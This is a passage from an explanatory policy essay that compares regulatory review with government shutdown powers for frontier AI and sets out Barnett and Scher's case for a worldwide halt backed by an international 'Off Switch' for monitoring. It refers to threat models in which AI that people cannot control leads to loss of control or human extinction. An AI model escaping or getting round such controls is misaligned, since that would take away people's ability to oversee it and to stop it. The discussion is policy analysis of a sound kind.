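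Supporters of oversight without a shutdown power can cite the same order as a warning about emergency powers. With regular review, most arguments would take place at a calmer time, and companies could still stop their own models in an emergency. But review will miss some flaws, as the FAA's did, and a company may refuse to act on a flaw. If the law includes no shutdown power, officials can still improvise one, as they did in June, with fewer protections for the company than section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would provide.

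Having both powers seems the best of these options for most dangers, because review catches some flaws early and a shutdown can limit the damage from those it misses. The most serious objection is that this gives the government a lot of power. A company that depends on the regulator's goodwill for its next release may not dare to challenge a shutdown, and officials who can threaten a shutdown may extract concessions during a review. Separate decision-makers, published findings and a prompt court hearing would reduce these risks, but a determined administration could still misuse both powers.

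Barnett and Scher argue that governments should go further and eventually halt frontier development worldwide. They think companies are on course to build AI that far surpasses people in every strategically important activity without knowing how to control it, and that the likely result is human extinction. If they are right, missing one flaw in a review or issuing a shutdown order one day late could be fatal, so learning through repeated testing and correction would no longer be safe. Their halt would last until researchers had good reason to believe development could safely resume, which might take decades.

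They would first build what they call an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activities internationally. It would cover AI development worldwide, not just one company's model as a kill switch would. They rate a halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium-risk for locking in harmful values or a lasting authoritarian regime. They rate light regulation as high-risk for loss of control and misuse. These ratings are their own judgements, and someone who thinks AI is easier to control would rate the risks quite differently.

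*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll in which half of US adults said AI development should be paused. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

The biggest obstacle is getting rival countries to agree to a halt and keep to it. If the United States stopped alone, Chinese developers could continue, and people would keep using model weights they had already downloaded. Inspectors could watch the large data centres that frontier training needs today, but they would have to monitor ever smaller ones as researchers learned to train strong models with less computing power. Over decades that could require very intrusive surveillance. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt would be hard to implement, would slow the benefits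 from AI, and is not a complete strategy.

The Off Switch is easier to defend than the halt, because governments could build it without first agreeing on how likely extinction is. An ordinary regulator that never intended to halt the whole field would also benefit from knowing where large training runs take place and being able to stop them.
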